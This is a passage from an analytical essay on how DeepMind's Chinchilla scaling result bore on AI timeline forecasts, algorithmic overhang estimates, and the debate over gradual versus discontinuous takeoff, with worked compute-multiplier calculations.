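Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage under the Kaplan law, while the Chinchilla curve flattens towards a floor of about 1.82.

Nardo warned against taking the comparison at face value, because the Kaplan law lets loss approach zero and so has to fail at very large scale. Kaplan and colleagues had expected their laws to break down at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, not far above the compute used to train Gopher. A forecaster who took that warning seriously would not have expected a loss of 1.05 and had no reason to be disappointed. The two teams also used different text and tokenisers. Some text is easier to predict, so even a real difference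 of 0.2 in loss might reflect the text rather than the models.

Anyone who had extended the 2020 curve to a target loss and read off a date would get a later date from the new formula, or no date at all if the target is below the lowest loss the formula allows. But the original date was already unreliable, because nobody knew which loss corresponds to transformative AI.

In the 2022 discussion, nostalgebraist saw the slight bend in DeepMind's results as a sign that returns to compute were already starting to fall. Nostalgebraist also suspected that the learning-rate problem in the Kaplan experiments had made loss appear to fall faster with data than it does. That suspicion is compatible with DeepMind's advice to use more data, because data can be the better use of extra compute even if it helps less than people had thought.

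### How forecasters used the result

Cotra published her revised timelines about four months after the DeepMind paper. She gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036, up from the 15% she gave in 2020, and moved her median to 2040. She also gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050.

Cotra kept the model size fixed and took Chinchilla as a reason to expect that training would need more data, but other changes affected her forecast more. The largest was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured systems able to do nearly all the work of scientists. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since those systems could then quickly develop the rest. She also found that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. That correction alone roughly cancels the tenfold increase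 Hilton had calculated.

Epoch AI used a different method in its 2023 "Direct Approach". According to Besiroglu and colleagues, it used DeepMind's constants to set an upper bound on the compute needed for models that can replace human researchers. Epoch estimated how long a passage a model could write that would still pass for human writing, without making any assumption about the size of the brain. It reasoned that a model able to produce research papers indistinguishable from a scientist's could do at least that part of a scientist's job.

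The link to loss comes from information theory. Suppose an ideal judge, who knows the true probability of every token, reads a human text and considers whether the model could have written it. Each token gives the judge, on average, an amount of evidence equal to L − E, the model's loss minus the irreducible loss. The judge reaches odds of 100 to 1 that a human wrote the text after about

k = ln(100) / (L − E)

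tokens. For Chinchilla, L − E is about 0.157 by the corrected formula, so k is about 29 tokens. For a model to hold out over 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a research paper, L − E would have to fall to about 0.0005.

Reaching that level would take around 10³⁸ FLOP with the corrected constants and around 10⁴¹ with DeepMind's published ones, more than a thousand times as much. This simple version overstates the compute needed, because human judges need much more text than an ideal judge would, and Epoch AI allowed for that. Small errors in the exponents can still change such a forecast greatly, especially when it extends the formula more than twelve orders of magnitude beyond the compute used for Llama 3. Because the target is a level of loss, a more efficient training method brings the forecast date closer, as Kokotajlo thought it should.

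Another forecaster, Tom Davidson, updated Biological Anchors in 2023 to include AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Many forecasters now think 2043 looks late too. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews a later comparison of both forecasts against Epoch AI data. Cotra had expected improved methods to make compute about 30% more effective each year, but the comparison puts the actual increase at about threefold a year. Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when run with the measured growth rates.

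This error matters far more than the dispute about the data exponent, because the gap between 1.3-fold and threefold annual growth compounds to a factor of ten in less than three years. Cotra had based her figure mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy fell 44-fold in seven years, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Chinchilla was itself an improvement in method, so it was more useful as evidence about this growth rate than as a correction to the amount of data a brain-sized model needs.

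### Why an earlier date does not imply a sudden takeoff

A forecast such as Biological Anchors gives the year when some threshold becomes affordable, but doesn't describe how capability changes before or after it. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If both doublings come ten years sooner, the takeoff is just as slow.

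The reasons for revising a date can still matter to the takeoff dispute. If AI systems can automate AI research before they can do most other work, as Cotra came to expect, progress could speed up sharply once they automate that research. In contrast, a cheaper way to train models makes both weaker and stronger systems arrive earlier.

Yudkowsky criticised Biological Anchors partly because he expected a new paradigm to arrive before the 2050s and make its calculations irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, his preference for earlier dates has held up well, but no such paradigm had appeared by 2026, and the rapid progress came from deep learning.

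Cotra shortened her median timeline by more than ten years, but she still did not expect a discontinuous jump from "stumbling upon a deep core of intelligence". When a commenter suggested that the ability to automate AI research might be such a core, Cotra replied that coding models already helped researchers a little and would take over more complex parts of the work over time. She thought this could happen quickly, but she did not expect a period with "not much going on until something snaps into place".

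## Whether the result revealed an algorithmic overhang

Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on roughly the same compute, so some readers saw it as evidence of an overhang, meaning capability that people could gain quickly because most of what it requires already exists. Nardo, for example, counted Chinchilla as a reason for shorter timelines because laboratories could improve their models immediately, without larger budgets or new algorithms. Whether Chinchilla revealed an overhang depends on what people mean by the term and how much compute the better method saves.

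### Three meanings of overhang

Some people use "overhang" to mean spare hardware that could run copies of a model. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a laboratory that has just finished training can run many copies on the same machines. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guesses that training GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs and that about eight can run it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and running it takes 2N per token, so the compute used for training could instead run the model on 3D tokens.

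AI Impacts itself uses the term instead for training compute that laboratories could use but don't. The usual example is a legal cap on the size of training runs. If a government suddenly lifted the cap, laboratories might jump to the size they would have reached gradually without it. They might also fall short, because a team probably does better on a run of 10²⁸ FLOP if it did one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before.

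An algorithmic overhang is capability that existing hardware could deliver if people knew and used a better method. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* calls this the software efficiency overhang and treats it separately from unspent money and possible hardware improvements. In that model, this overhang affects takeoff speed the most because it is the largest of the three reserves and AI researchers could use it up fastest. The model's numbers are illustrative, and many are arbitrary.

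Chinchilla could illustrate an algorithmic overhang. DeepMind divided the same compute differently between model size and training data, without drawing on idle chips. The new split also increased the spare capacity for running copies of the trained model. Gopher could process about 900 billion tokens with the compute used to train it, while Chinchilla could process 4.2 trillion. Under the Chinchilla rule, this capacity grows as the square root of training compute, so 100 times the compute allows 10 times as much use, compared with about 3.5 times under the Kaplan rule.

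AI Impacts doubted that barring laboratories from larger training runs would lead them to find better methods faster, because it was unclear why they wouldn't already have been making as much progress as they could. Before Chinchilla, laboratories probably made less progress than they could have because they trusted a published rule for choosing model size.

### How much compute Gopher's performance required

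To measure the overhang, one can compare the compute DeepMind spent on Gopher with the least compute that would have reached the same loss. By DeepMind's published formula, the two avoidable parts of Gopher's loss are

406.4 / (2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34 = 0.0521 from limited parameters

410.7 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 0.2511 from limited data

or 0.3032 in total. The cheapest model with the same total divides it differently. At the optimum, α times the parameter part equals β times the data part, where α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 are the two exponents. The parameter part is therefore 0.28/0.62 of the total, and the data part is 0.34/0.62:

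406.4 / N^0.34 = 0.1370, so N ≈ 16.3 billion

410.7 / D^0.28 = 0.1663, so D ≈ 1.31 trillion

C = 6ND ≈ 1.28 × 10²³ FLOP

Training Gopher took 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP, which gives a compute multiplier of 3.9. On this estimate, DeepMind could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of the compute.

The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues reduce this considerably. Gopher's avoidable loss is then 0.0503 from limited parameters and 0.1321 from limited data, or 0.1824 in total. With α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, the best division is

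482.01 / N^0.3478 = 0.0935, so N ≈ 47 billion

2,085.43 / D^0.3658 = 0.0889, so D ≈ 886 billion

C = 6ND ≈ 2.50 × 10²³ FLOP

and the multiplier is 2.0. The corrected formula attributes about half as much loss to Gopher's shortage of text, so fixing the shortage saves less. Rounding accounts for part of the difference, since DeepMind's unrounded constants give 3.1.

The same calculation for other models of the period shows how the saving depends on the amount of text per parameter.

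| Model | Tokens per parameter | Compute multiplier, original constants | Compute multiplier, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.5 | 6.3 | 2.9 |

From GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, laboratories made models larger without adding text, and the potential saving almost doubled.

Nardo estimated that Google wasted 74.9% of PaLM's compute, or about $9 million of a $12 million training run. This corresponds to a multiplier of 4, but the estimate is based on 585 billion training tokens, while Google reported 780 billion. The lower figure may be a count of words, since a token is often about three quarters of a word. With 780 billion tokens, the waste is 72% under the original constants and 42%, or about $5 million, under the corrected ones. Nardo was right that the waste was large, but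 it was less than half of PaLM's compute.

Even the corrected multipliers are predictions, because nobody trained a 47-billion-parameter model on 886 billion tokens to see whether it would match Gopher. The formula is least reliable for models trained on very little text for their size, because Besiroglu and colleagues fitted it without five such runs, some of which had unusually high losses. The true saving for a model such as Megatron-Turing NLG could therefore be larger.

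A 47-billion-parameter model also needs only about a sixth of Gopher's compute for each token it processes, so a company with many users would save more compute than the training multiplier of 2.0 indicates.

### Why the saving grows with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculated how much the Chinchilla rule would save a laboratory that had followed the Kaplan rule exactly. They assumed that DeepMind's original formula gives the true loss. For each budget they split the compute by the Kaplan rule, found the resulting loss, and worked out how much compute the best split would need to match it. The compute multiplier is

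M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,737.9 / C^0.2482 + 20.337 / C^0.0756)^6.512

The two terms in the brackets are the losses from limited parameters and limited data under the Kaplan rule. The parameter term falls fairly fast as compute grows. The data term falls very slowly, because the rule adds little text and extra text reduces the loss only modestly. With the best split, the whole avoidable loss would fall as C^−0.154, which is proportionally about twice as fast as the data term. The gap therefore widens as compute grows, and each tenfold increase in compute eventually multiplies the compute saving by about 3.2.

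At 10²³ FLOP, for example, the terms are 0.056 and 0.371, which add up to 0.427. Raising this to the power 6.512 gives 0.00394, and multiplying by 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × 10²³, or 1,850, gives 7.3. (A simpler approximation in the paper, 6.13 × 10⁻¹² × C^0.508, gives only 3.0 at this budget because it drops the parameter term.)

The table applies the formula at three budgets. The last column repeats the calculation with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

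| Training compute (FLOP) | Split under the Kaplan rule | Compute multiplier, original constants | Compute multiplier, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10²³ | 222 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.4 trillion parameters, 259 billion tokens | 46 | 17 |

The larger multipliers are hypothetical, since no laboratory trained a 6.4-trillion-parameter model on 259 billion tokens. For Gopher's budget, the formula gives a multiplier of 13 for a model that followed the Kaplan rule and, with the same constants, 3.9 for the real Gopher. Gopher followed the convention of training on 300 billion tokens, which was 2.6 times as much text as the Kaplan rule would have given it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which rule many developers followed.

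An earlier estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also rises with scale, but less steeply than the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. It puts the multiplier at 1.75 for models like GPT-2 and 4 for models like PaLM. The estimates seem to differ mostly because the two groups interpret the Kaplan rule differently. Ho and colleagues describe GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter as close to the rule's ratio, whereas the equations that Gundlach and colleagues use give about 0.2. Ho and colleagues' figure of 4 for PaLM is close to the 3.6 calculated above from PaLM's actual size and amount of training text, so it is the better guide to what laboratories lost in practice.

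At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a budget within the range of the original Kaplan experiments, the multiplier is almost exactly 1. Both rules lead to nearly the same model, so a researcher working at that scale would have gained almost nothing by switching. In this sense, the overhang did not exist for small models in 2020 and appeared only as laboratories applied the Kaplan rule to larger ones.

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could also slow the discovery of better methods, since some improvements look unimpressive in small experiments. But DeepMind's small isoFLOP experiments revealed the Chinchilla scaling trend without a frontier training run.

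### The gain compared with ordinary progress in methods

The size of a twofold saving can be judged against how fast methods usually improve. Ho and colleagues estimated this rate from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, using the models' scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They fitted a version of DeepMind's formula in which each parameter and token counts for more every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year.

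At that rate, the saving for Gopher equals about eight months of ordinary progress with the corrected constants and 16 months with the original ones. The same team estimates that the transformer gave a compute multiplier of 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 46. The central estimate equals nearly two years of progress. The Chinchilla rule was therefore a valuable improvement, but smaller than the transformer, the best-known improvement of the previous decade.

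The comparison is rough because Ho and colleagues measure progress over several years, and their method cannot reliably separate one innovation from another. It also counts better training text as progress in methods. Their estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large. They also found that growth in compute improved performance more than new methods did, with 60% to 95% of the gains coming from larger models and datasets.

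Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the source of such a large gain. They trained small transformers and removed recent improvements one at a time, including newer activation functions, ways of encoding word order, and optimisers. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer itself, made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, a type of network used before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

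They then compared LSTMs and transformers across a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. When they extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the switch from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the change of rule accounts for about a sixth of the progress they could explain.

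That share is probably too high, because it is based on DeepMind's original constants and on the assumption that laboratories followed the Kaplan rule exactly. The corrected constants reduce 3.7 to about 2.4. The total is also very uncertain, because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. If the measured difference between the two designs' scaling exponents is wrong by 25% either way, the total ranges from 485 to nearly 36,000. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument that Ho and colleagues' method overstates progress about tenfold, because developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time.

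Other work from late 2025 points towards faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. The estimates are based on tests such as exams, mathematics and programming, so improvements that do little for text prediction can still raise them.

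Part of the disagreement is about what to compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use a later design, which activates only part of the network for each token. Methods seem to improve by about 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with size, but not at all when they are compared with ordinary transformers, because the later design keeps the same twofold advantage at every size. A yearly rate therefore means little without a fixed baseline, and much of the measured progress in methods may come from larger budgets. The Chinchilla rule's value in months of progress likewise depends on the size of model a laboratory wants to train.

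### Whether one missed error suggests others

Some readers were more interested in the mistake than in the saving, because if the leading laboratories had all misjudged something as basic as the size of their models, they might have missed other improvements too.

Nardo noticed that the Kaplan rule discouraged laboratories from training on more than about 300 billion tokens, so they didn't do the runs that would have shown it was wrong. Other mistaken rules of thumb could last for the same reason. This is most likely where a full-size test is expensive and a small one looks reassuring, as it did here.

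Matt Goldenberg objected that the discovery leaves one fewer large gain to find. He thought the right conclusion depends on a person's prior beliefs. Someone who was sure that the field contained exactly five large errors should now expect four more, but someone who was unsure how careful the field is should become more suspicious. For example, this second person might have thought the chance of a large error in any standard practice was equally likely to be 5% or 30%, an average of 17.5%. If the first practice they check contains an error, 30% becomes six times as likely as 5%, and the average for the next practice rises to about 26%. The increase should be smaller if people hear only about checks that find an error.

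Since then, Czech and colleagues have found that errors in the isoFLOP method waste little compute, but Kim and colleagues' weight-decay results suggest a larger fault in how laboratories train on scarce text, at least for small models.

The later evidence suggests that more improvements remain but that few are as large as Chinchilla's. Improvements also overlap, so if there were five undiscovered changes that would each halve the compute needed, together they might reduce it by much less than a factor of 32.

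### The argument from the brain

The brain is a different reason to expect large gains, and Nardo's comparison with a runner whose shoelaces are untied is based on it. The comparison works only for someone who already knows that the runner made good time to the halfway point. Otherwise, learning that her shoelaces are untied would be a reason to expect a slower finish.

On this view, the flaw in language models is that they need too much text. Under the Kaplan rule, models were limited mainly by their number of parameters. The brain has far more parameters than any model of the time had, so it gave no reason to think models could manage with fewer. Under the Chinchilla rule, models are also limited by a shortage of text. Nardo estimates that Chinchilla trained on about 380 times as much text as a person encounters in 50 years.

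Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from how poorly current methods use compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. The human mind shows that much more efficient learning is possible, so someone might discover a learning method with far better returns to scale. If laboratories then applied it in the enormous data centres they built for the old methods, capabilities could rise suddenly. This would be a much larger algorithmic overhang than the one Chinchilla revealed.

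Jacob Cannell, commenting on Nardo's report, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same fact about the brain. He thought the language models of the time were "vastly too data-inefficient" to become generally intelligent, and that Chinchilla should reduce confidence in scaling laws. Progress since then counts against the idea that this inefficiency would soon stop models from improving. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models improved at a fairly steady rate through GPT-5 in 2025, although they still learned from far more text than any person reads.

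The brain is better evidence that models could learn from less text than that they could learn with less compute. In DeepMind's formula, saving text also saves compute. A method that made each token as useful as ten would reach the same loss with the same number of parameters and a tenth of the tokens, and so with a tenth of the compute. But the brain may learn from little text partly because it is so large. A model with 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly the number of synapses in the brain, would need about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on a person's 3.7 billion tokens, almost as much as PaLM used. The corrected formula predicts that a transformer of that size, trained on that much text, would reach a loss of about 2.5, much worse than Chinchilla's 1.97. The brain therefore seems to use its limited text better than a transformer could, but it doesn't show that similar results are possible with much less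 compute.

These figures are crude, since a synapse is not the same thing as a parameter and people also learn by seeing and acting. Kim and colleagues made training about five times more efficient in its use of text, but this took far more compute. A laboratory that found a method like the brain's might need most of its existing data centre capacity just to use it.

The commenter Paradiddle objected that nobody can schedule the discovery of such a method, and that even a known idea can be hard to make work at scale. Paradiddle considered forecasting new insights very different from forecasting when larger models will become affordable. Another commenter, Felix Hofstätter, argued that the Chinchilla result might even make timelines longer, because laboratories that run out of text will depend more on new ideas and less on growth in compute, which is easier to count on. Nardo replied with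 the shoelace comparison, which leaves the question of timing open.

### Whether reasoning training fits the same pattern

The reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1 looks like another case in which a new method got much more out of existing hardware. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models helped about as much as using ten times more compute in ordinary training. At the average rate Ho and colleagues found, that would be more than two years of progress, three times as much as the corrected estimate for Gopher. Their rate leaves out improvements of this kind.

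The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also shows a substantial gain. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, scores 1.77, while o1 scores 2.28 at its highest setting. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale, so the difference equals about 11 months of progress. Among the published examples, the best earlier model without reasoning training is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. It scores 1.97, so o1's lead over it is about seven months. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released after o1, also lacked reasoning training and scores only 2.09. The models differ in other ways too, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training.

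Chinchilla takes less compute to run than Gopher, whereas a reasoning model takes more each time it is used because it writes many more tokens before it answers. Some of the reasoning model's gain therefore comes from spending more compute on each answer, and only the rest is an algorithmic overhang in the strict sense. A tenfold saving in training compute isn't directly comparable with Gopher's twofold saving, which came with lower compute use per answer.

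Another difference is that a laboratory can gain only once from correcting the split between parameters and text, while with reasoning, OpenAI could keep adding compute, both to the new stage of training and to each answer. The returns diminish, however. Forethought points out that OpenAI's chart for o1 shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a straight line only because compute is on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires a larger increase in compute than the last.

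Reasoning training came more than two years after Chinchilla and probably brought a larger gain, which supports the broader claim that laboratories can miss large improvements for years. But it isn't clear that they could have had the same gain much earlier. Gundlach and colleagues think the benefits of reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. A model that almost never solves a problem gives the training process few good answers to reward, so the method may have helped little until ordinary training had made models good enough to learn from it.

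## Whether the result supports gradual or discontinuous progress

Nardo asked in 2022 whether Chinchilla should make people expect a gradual or sudden takeoff, but none of the eight implications in the report answers that question. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano seems to have said publicly what the result meant for their dispute. Anyone trying to work out which side it favours has to apply what the two men wrote in 2021 to a finding that came out six months later, and either man might disagree with how others apply his views.

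### The gradualist reading

On a gradualist reading, Chinchilla was a useful improvement of fairly ordinary size. Under the corrected loss formula, the new split roughly halved the compute needed to match Gopher. In a 2025 essay quoted by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds such savings, and that they are frequently about 1.2-fold, sometimes about twofold and occasionally about tenfold. Chinchilla's saving for Gopher belongs in the middle group. Even Gundlach and colleagues, whose assumptions make the saving larger, put it below tenfold across much of the range of compute that developers use.

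DeepMind also knew roughly what to expect, because its small experiments had predicted that a smaller model would beat Gopher. Someone inside the company could have watched the evidence build up with each isoFLOP curve, but outsiders saw one large step because DeepMind published the experiments and the finished model together.

Other laboratories then caught up quickly, and DeepMind gained no lasting lead, because anyone could read about the method and copy it. By September 2022 Nardo had counted more than 44 citations of the paper and found that most people in the field had accepted its conclusion. In February 2023 Meta released the first Llama models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost the same as Chinchilla.

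Byrnes suggests two reasons why the correction took so long. The wrong rule wasted little until training runs became very large, and the experiments that could reveal the error were expensive. The first reason fits the evidence well. It also suggests why such errors might not last, because the waste grows with the training run and a laboratory therefore has more to gain from checking its rule as the mistake starts to matter. The second reason is weaker, because Porian and colleagues later found the same answer with about 1% of GPT-3's training compute.

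Christiano had said he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost. The experiments by Porian and colleagues would have cost about $14,000 at the price per operation that Nardo assumed for PaLM, while the better split would have saved Google about $5 million on PaLM alone, a return of roughly 350 to 1. But Porian and colleagues knew what to look for, and the $14,000 leaves out salaries. If DeepMind's original study cost $500,000, the return on PaLM falls to tenfold, which Christiano had said would not surprise him in a case chosen for its success. DeepMind's paper has 22 authors, so the study may well have cost more. Savings on later models would raise the return again. These figures are some evidence against Christiano's claim, but they don't clearly refute it.

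The gain may have been modest only because DeepMind found the error early. If laboratories had followed the Kaplan rule exactly up to 10²⁵ FLOP, correcting it would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 17. A gradualist can answer that nobody would have kept using 17 times more compute than necessary, but this assumes that someone would have thought to check.

Yudkowsky had already raised a more general objection in 2021. In the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano, he predicted that after any fast takeoff people would find earlier systems that resembled the final one and conclude that nothing unprecedented had happened. His example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version was a clear precursor of the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods of finding them. He could say the same of Chinchilla's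 small experiments, but the objection has less force here because DeepMind made its prediction before the full-scale run.

However, that prediction was about loss. By the corrected formula, loss fell only from 2.00 for Gopher to 1.97 for Chinchilla, while wrong answers on the MMLU exam questions fell by a fifth, from 40.0% to 32.4%. The AI researcher Leo Gao makes the general point in *takes on takeoff* that smooth changes in compute, investment or loss can still produce jumps in what a system can do. The drop in wrong answers is hardly such a jump, but DeepMind could not have predicted it from its loss curves.

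### The discontinuity reading

A supporter of the discontinuity account can point out that the error lasted 26 months, from when Kaplan and colleagues published their rule in January 2020 until DeepMind corrected it. Some of the best-funded laboratories in the world missed the error in the meantime, although Christiano expected leading projects to have made the easy improvements already. The ratio of text to parameters is one of the first things a laboratory must decide, and few improvements seem easier to find than a better ratio.

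Chinchilla's improvement needed even less invention than AlphaGo, Yudkowsky's example of a small innovation that broke a trend. Capability rose without an increase in compute, so anyone forecasting AI progress only from the growth of computing budgets would have missed the gain.

The trend in model size did break sharply. Nardo expected laboratories to switch to the new rule at once, so models would suddenly get smaller and train on more text. By the report's own trend lines, a typical model in April 2022 would shrink to about a third of its expected size and train on about twice as much text. In 2020 and 2021 people often used parameter counts as a rough measure of progress, and by that measure the field would have seemed to go backwards. Christiano's preferred measure, the compute needed for a fixed task, would have shown an improvement.

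In his list of possible causes of discontinuity, Gao thinks that whether a small group could surprise everyone with a breakthrough depends on how efficient the market for research is. He was very uncertain about that efficiency. It also depends on whether a new technique works well immediately or takes time to match the best existing systems. Christiano expects a new approach in any large field to start out worse than the old one, so that observers can watch it catch up. Chinchilla was unusual in having no such phase, and the first model of its size trained by the new rule beat nearly everything before it.

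Chinchilla's immediate success gives the discontinuity account limited support. It was possible because DeepMind changed the ratio of model size to training data in a method that already worked. DeepMind reused the transformer, the training software and most of the text collection from Gopher. A new kind of AI would have none of these advantages and would probably need the period of catching up that Christiano describes.

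Gao also describes breakthroughs that work only above a certain scale, so that many people would find them at around the same time. The Chinchilla rule resembles these because it gives almost no improvement at 10¹⁹ FLOP. If it is one of them, another laboratory would probably have found it soon without DeepMind. The discovery would then depend less on one team's insight, but it would be no easier to predict by extrapolating from small models.

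The case therefore counts against Christiano's confidence that leading projects search thoroughly for improvements. It counts less against his forecast of smooth progress, because he expected few very large improvements and a twofold saving in compute isn't one. To support Yudkowsky's view, an overlooked improvement would have to be large enough to carry a system past a threshold before anyone could respond, and Chinchilla's was not.

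### How far ahead of the forecasts Chinchilla was

Forecasters had put numbers on expected progress before the result came out. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned predictions through the forecasting platform Hypermind. The best MMLU score at the time was about 44%. The forecasters expected 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023, a rise of 6.3 percentage points in a year. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points, so its lead is worth

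7.6 / 6.3 ≈ 1.2 years

of expected progress. But Gopher, at 60.0%, had already passed the 2022 forecast six months early. On a straight line through the two forecasts, a score of 60.0% was due in December 2022, and Gopher reached it a year ahead of schedule. Chinchilla's 67.6% was due in early 2024 and came almost two years ahead. The new training method thus moved the field forward by about 11 months relative to the forecasts, after allowing for the four months between the two models.

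The forecasters may have expected too little progress. The table compares Chinchilla's lead with the progress laboratories made before and after it, using the scores of GPT-3 (43.9%) and GPT-4 (86.4%).

| Period used to measure the pace | Points gained per year | Time needed for 7.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, June 2022 to June 2023 | 6.3 | 14 months |
| GPT-3 to Gopher, May 2020 to December 2021 | 10.5 | 9 months |
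| Chinchilla to GPT-4, March 2022 to March 2023 | 19.6 | 5 months |

If the best score had kept rising at its pace from GPT-3 to Gopher, it would have reached about 63.2% by the time Chinchilla appeared. Chinchilla scored 4.4 points higher, which put it five months ahead of that trend. Progress in the following year was faster still, although GPT-4 also used far more compute.

Google announced PaLM about a week after the Chinchilla paper and reported a score of 69.3%, slightly higher than Chinchilla's. PaLM had the old, lopsided ratio of parameters to training data and took more than four times as much compute. The field would therefore have reached that level at about the same time without DeepMind's discovery, though with much more compute. This is strong evidence that Chinchilla did not raise the best available performance far above its existing trend.

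*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the first results still landed far out in the right tail of the predictions made by Steinhardt's forecasters, who had considered such rapid progress very unlikely. The forecasting platform may explain part of this error. A forecaster commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* said that Hypermind limited how much uncertainty people could enter, and gave a 40% chance that their 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if the platform had allowed a wider range.

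The same commenter did not think the limit could explain the result on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters had expected a best score of about 13%, but Minerva, which Google made by training PaLM further on mathematical text, reached 50.3%. The larger of the two surprises therefore came from a model that used the pre-Chinchilla ratio of parameters to training data. The forecasts failed because people underestimated AI progress generally, and Chinchilla accounts for only part of that.

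### Comparison with discontinuities in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity in any technology as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. In computer chess, for example, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007.

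AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) searched the history of technology for large discontinuities. It found ten events that clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at once on at least one measure, and another 53 that were smaller or less certain. Chinchilla's five to eleven months of progress on MMLU would fall far short of the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses in its individual case studies.

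Whether progress counts as discontinuous can depend on which trend a person extends. When AI Impacts treated land speed records as a single straight line, it found no discontinuity of more than ten years. When it split the same records into several lines, it found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Chinchilla's result is less sensitive to this choice, because every pace in the table above gives a lead of at most slightly more than a year.

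But MMLU could never have shown a ten-year discontinuity. Gopher was 40 points short of a perfect score, and at the pace from GPT-3 to Gopher the field would cover 40 points in less than four years. Even a flawless model released the next day would have been only four years ahead of the trend. Compute savings have no such ceiling, but there the standard is extremely demanding. At the 2.8-fold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, ten years of progress is

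2.8¹⁰ ≈ 30,000

so a single method would have to cut the compute needed by a factor of 30,000. The transformer, at about sevenfold, falls far short of that too.

Chinchilla was not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. This supports the gradualist view less than it seems to, because a jump much smaller than the standard requires could still matter in a field that moves so fast. If a laboratory gained two years on its rivals and kept its method secret, the rivals might have no time to respond. AI Impacts finds no convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where they are very rare, but it treats the question as open.

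### A single saving and a feedback loop

Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement helps produce the next. A one-off saving in compute, even a large one, puts a laboratory ahead, but its methods then improve at the same rate as before, so the saving does not by itself cause a takeoff.

Davidson modelled how this could happen in his 2023 update of Biological Anchors. He ranks AI systems by effective compute, the training compute they would need if methods had not improved since a fixed date. He then estimates how much more effective compute it takes to automate all cognitive work than to automate a fifth of it. His estimates range from 10 times more to a billion times more, with the most weight around 10,000. A twofold saving like Chinchilla's covers about 7.5% of a 10,000-fold gap on a logarithmic scale.

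The acceleration comes from AI systems that do AI research. Davidson gives a rough calculation for the point at which they can replace human researchers entirely. About 20,000 good researchers were doubling the efficiency of software every two years, which makes 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He assumes that later doublings will be 100 times harder and need 4 million. Suppose a laboratory trains its system with 10³² FLOP over four months and afterwards uses a tenth of the same machines to run copies, each needing 10¹⁶ operations per second. Four months is about 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies is

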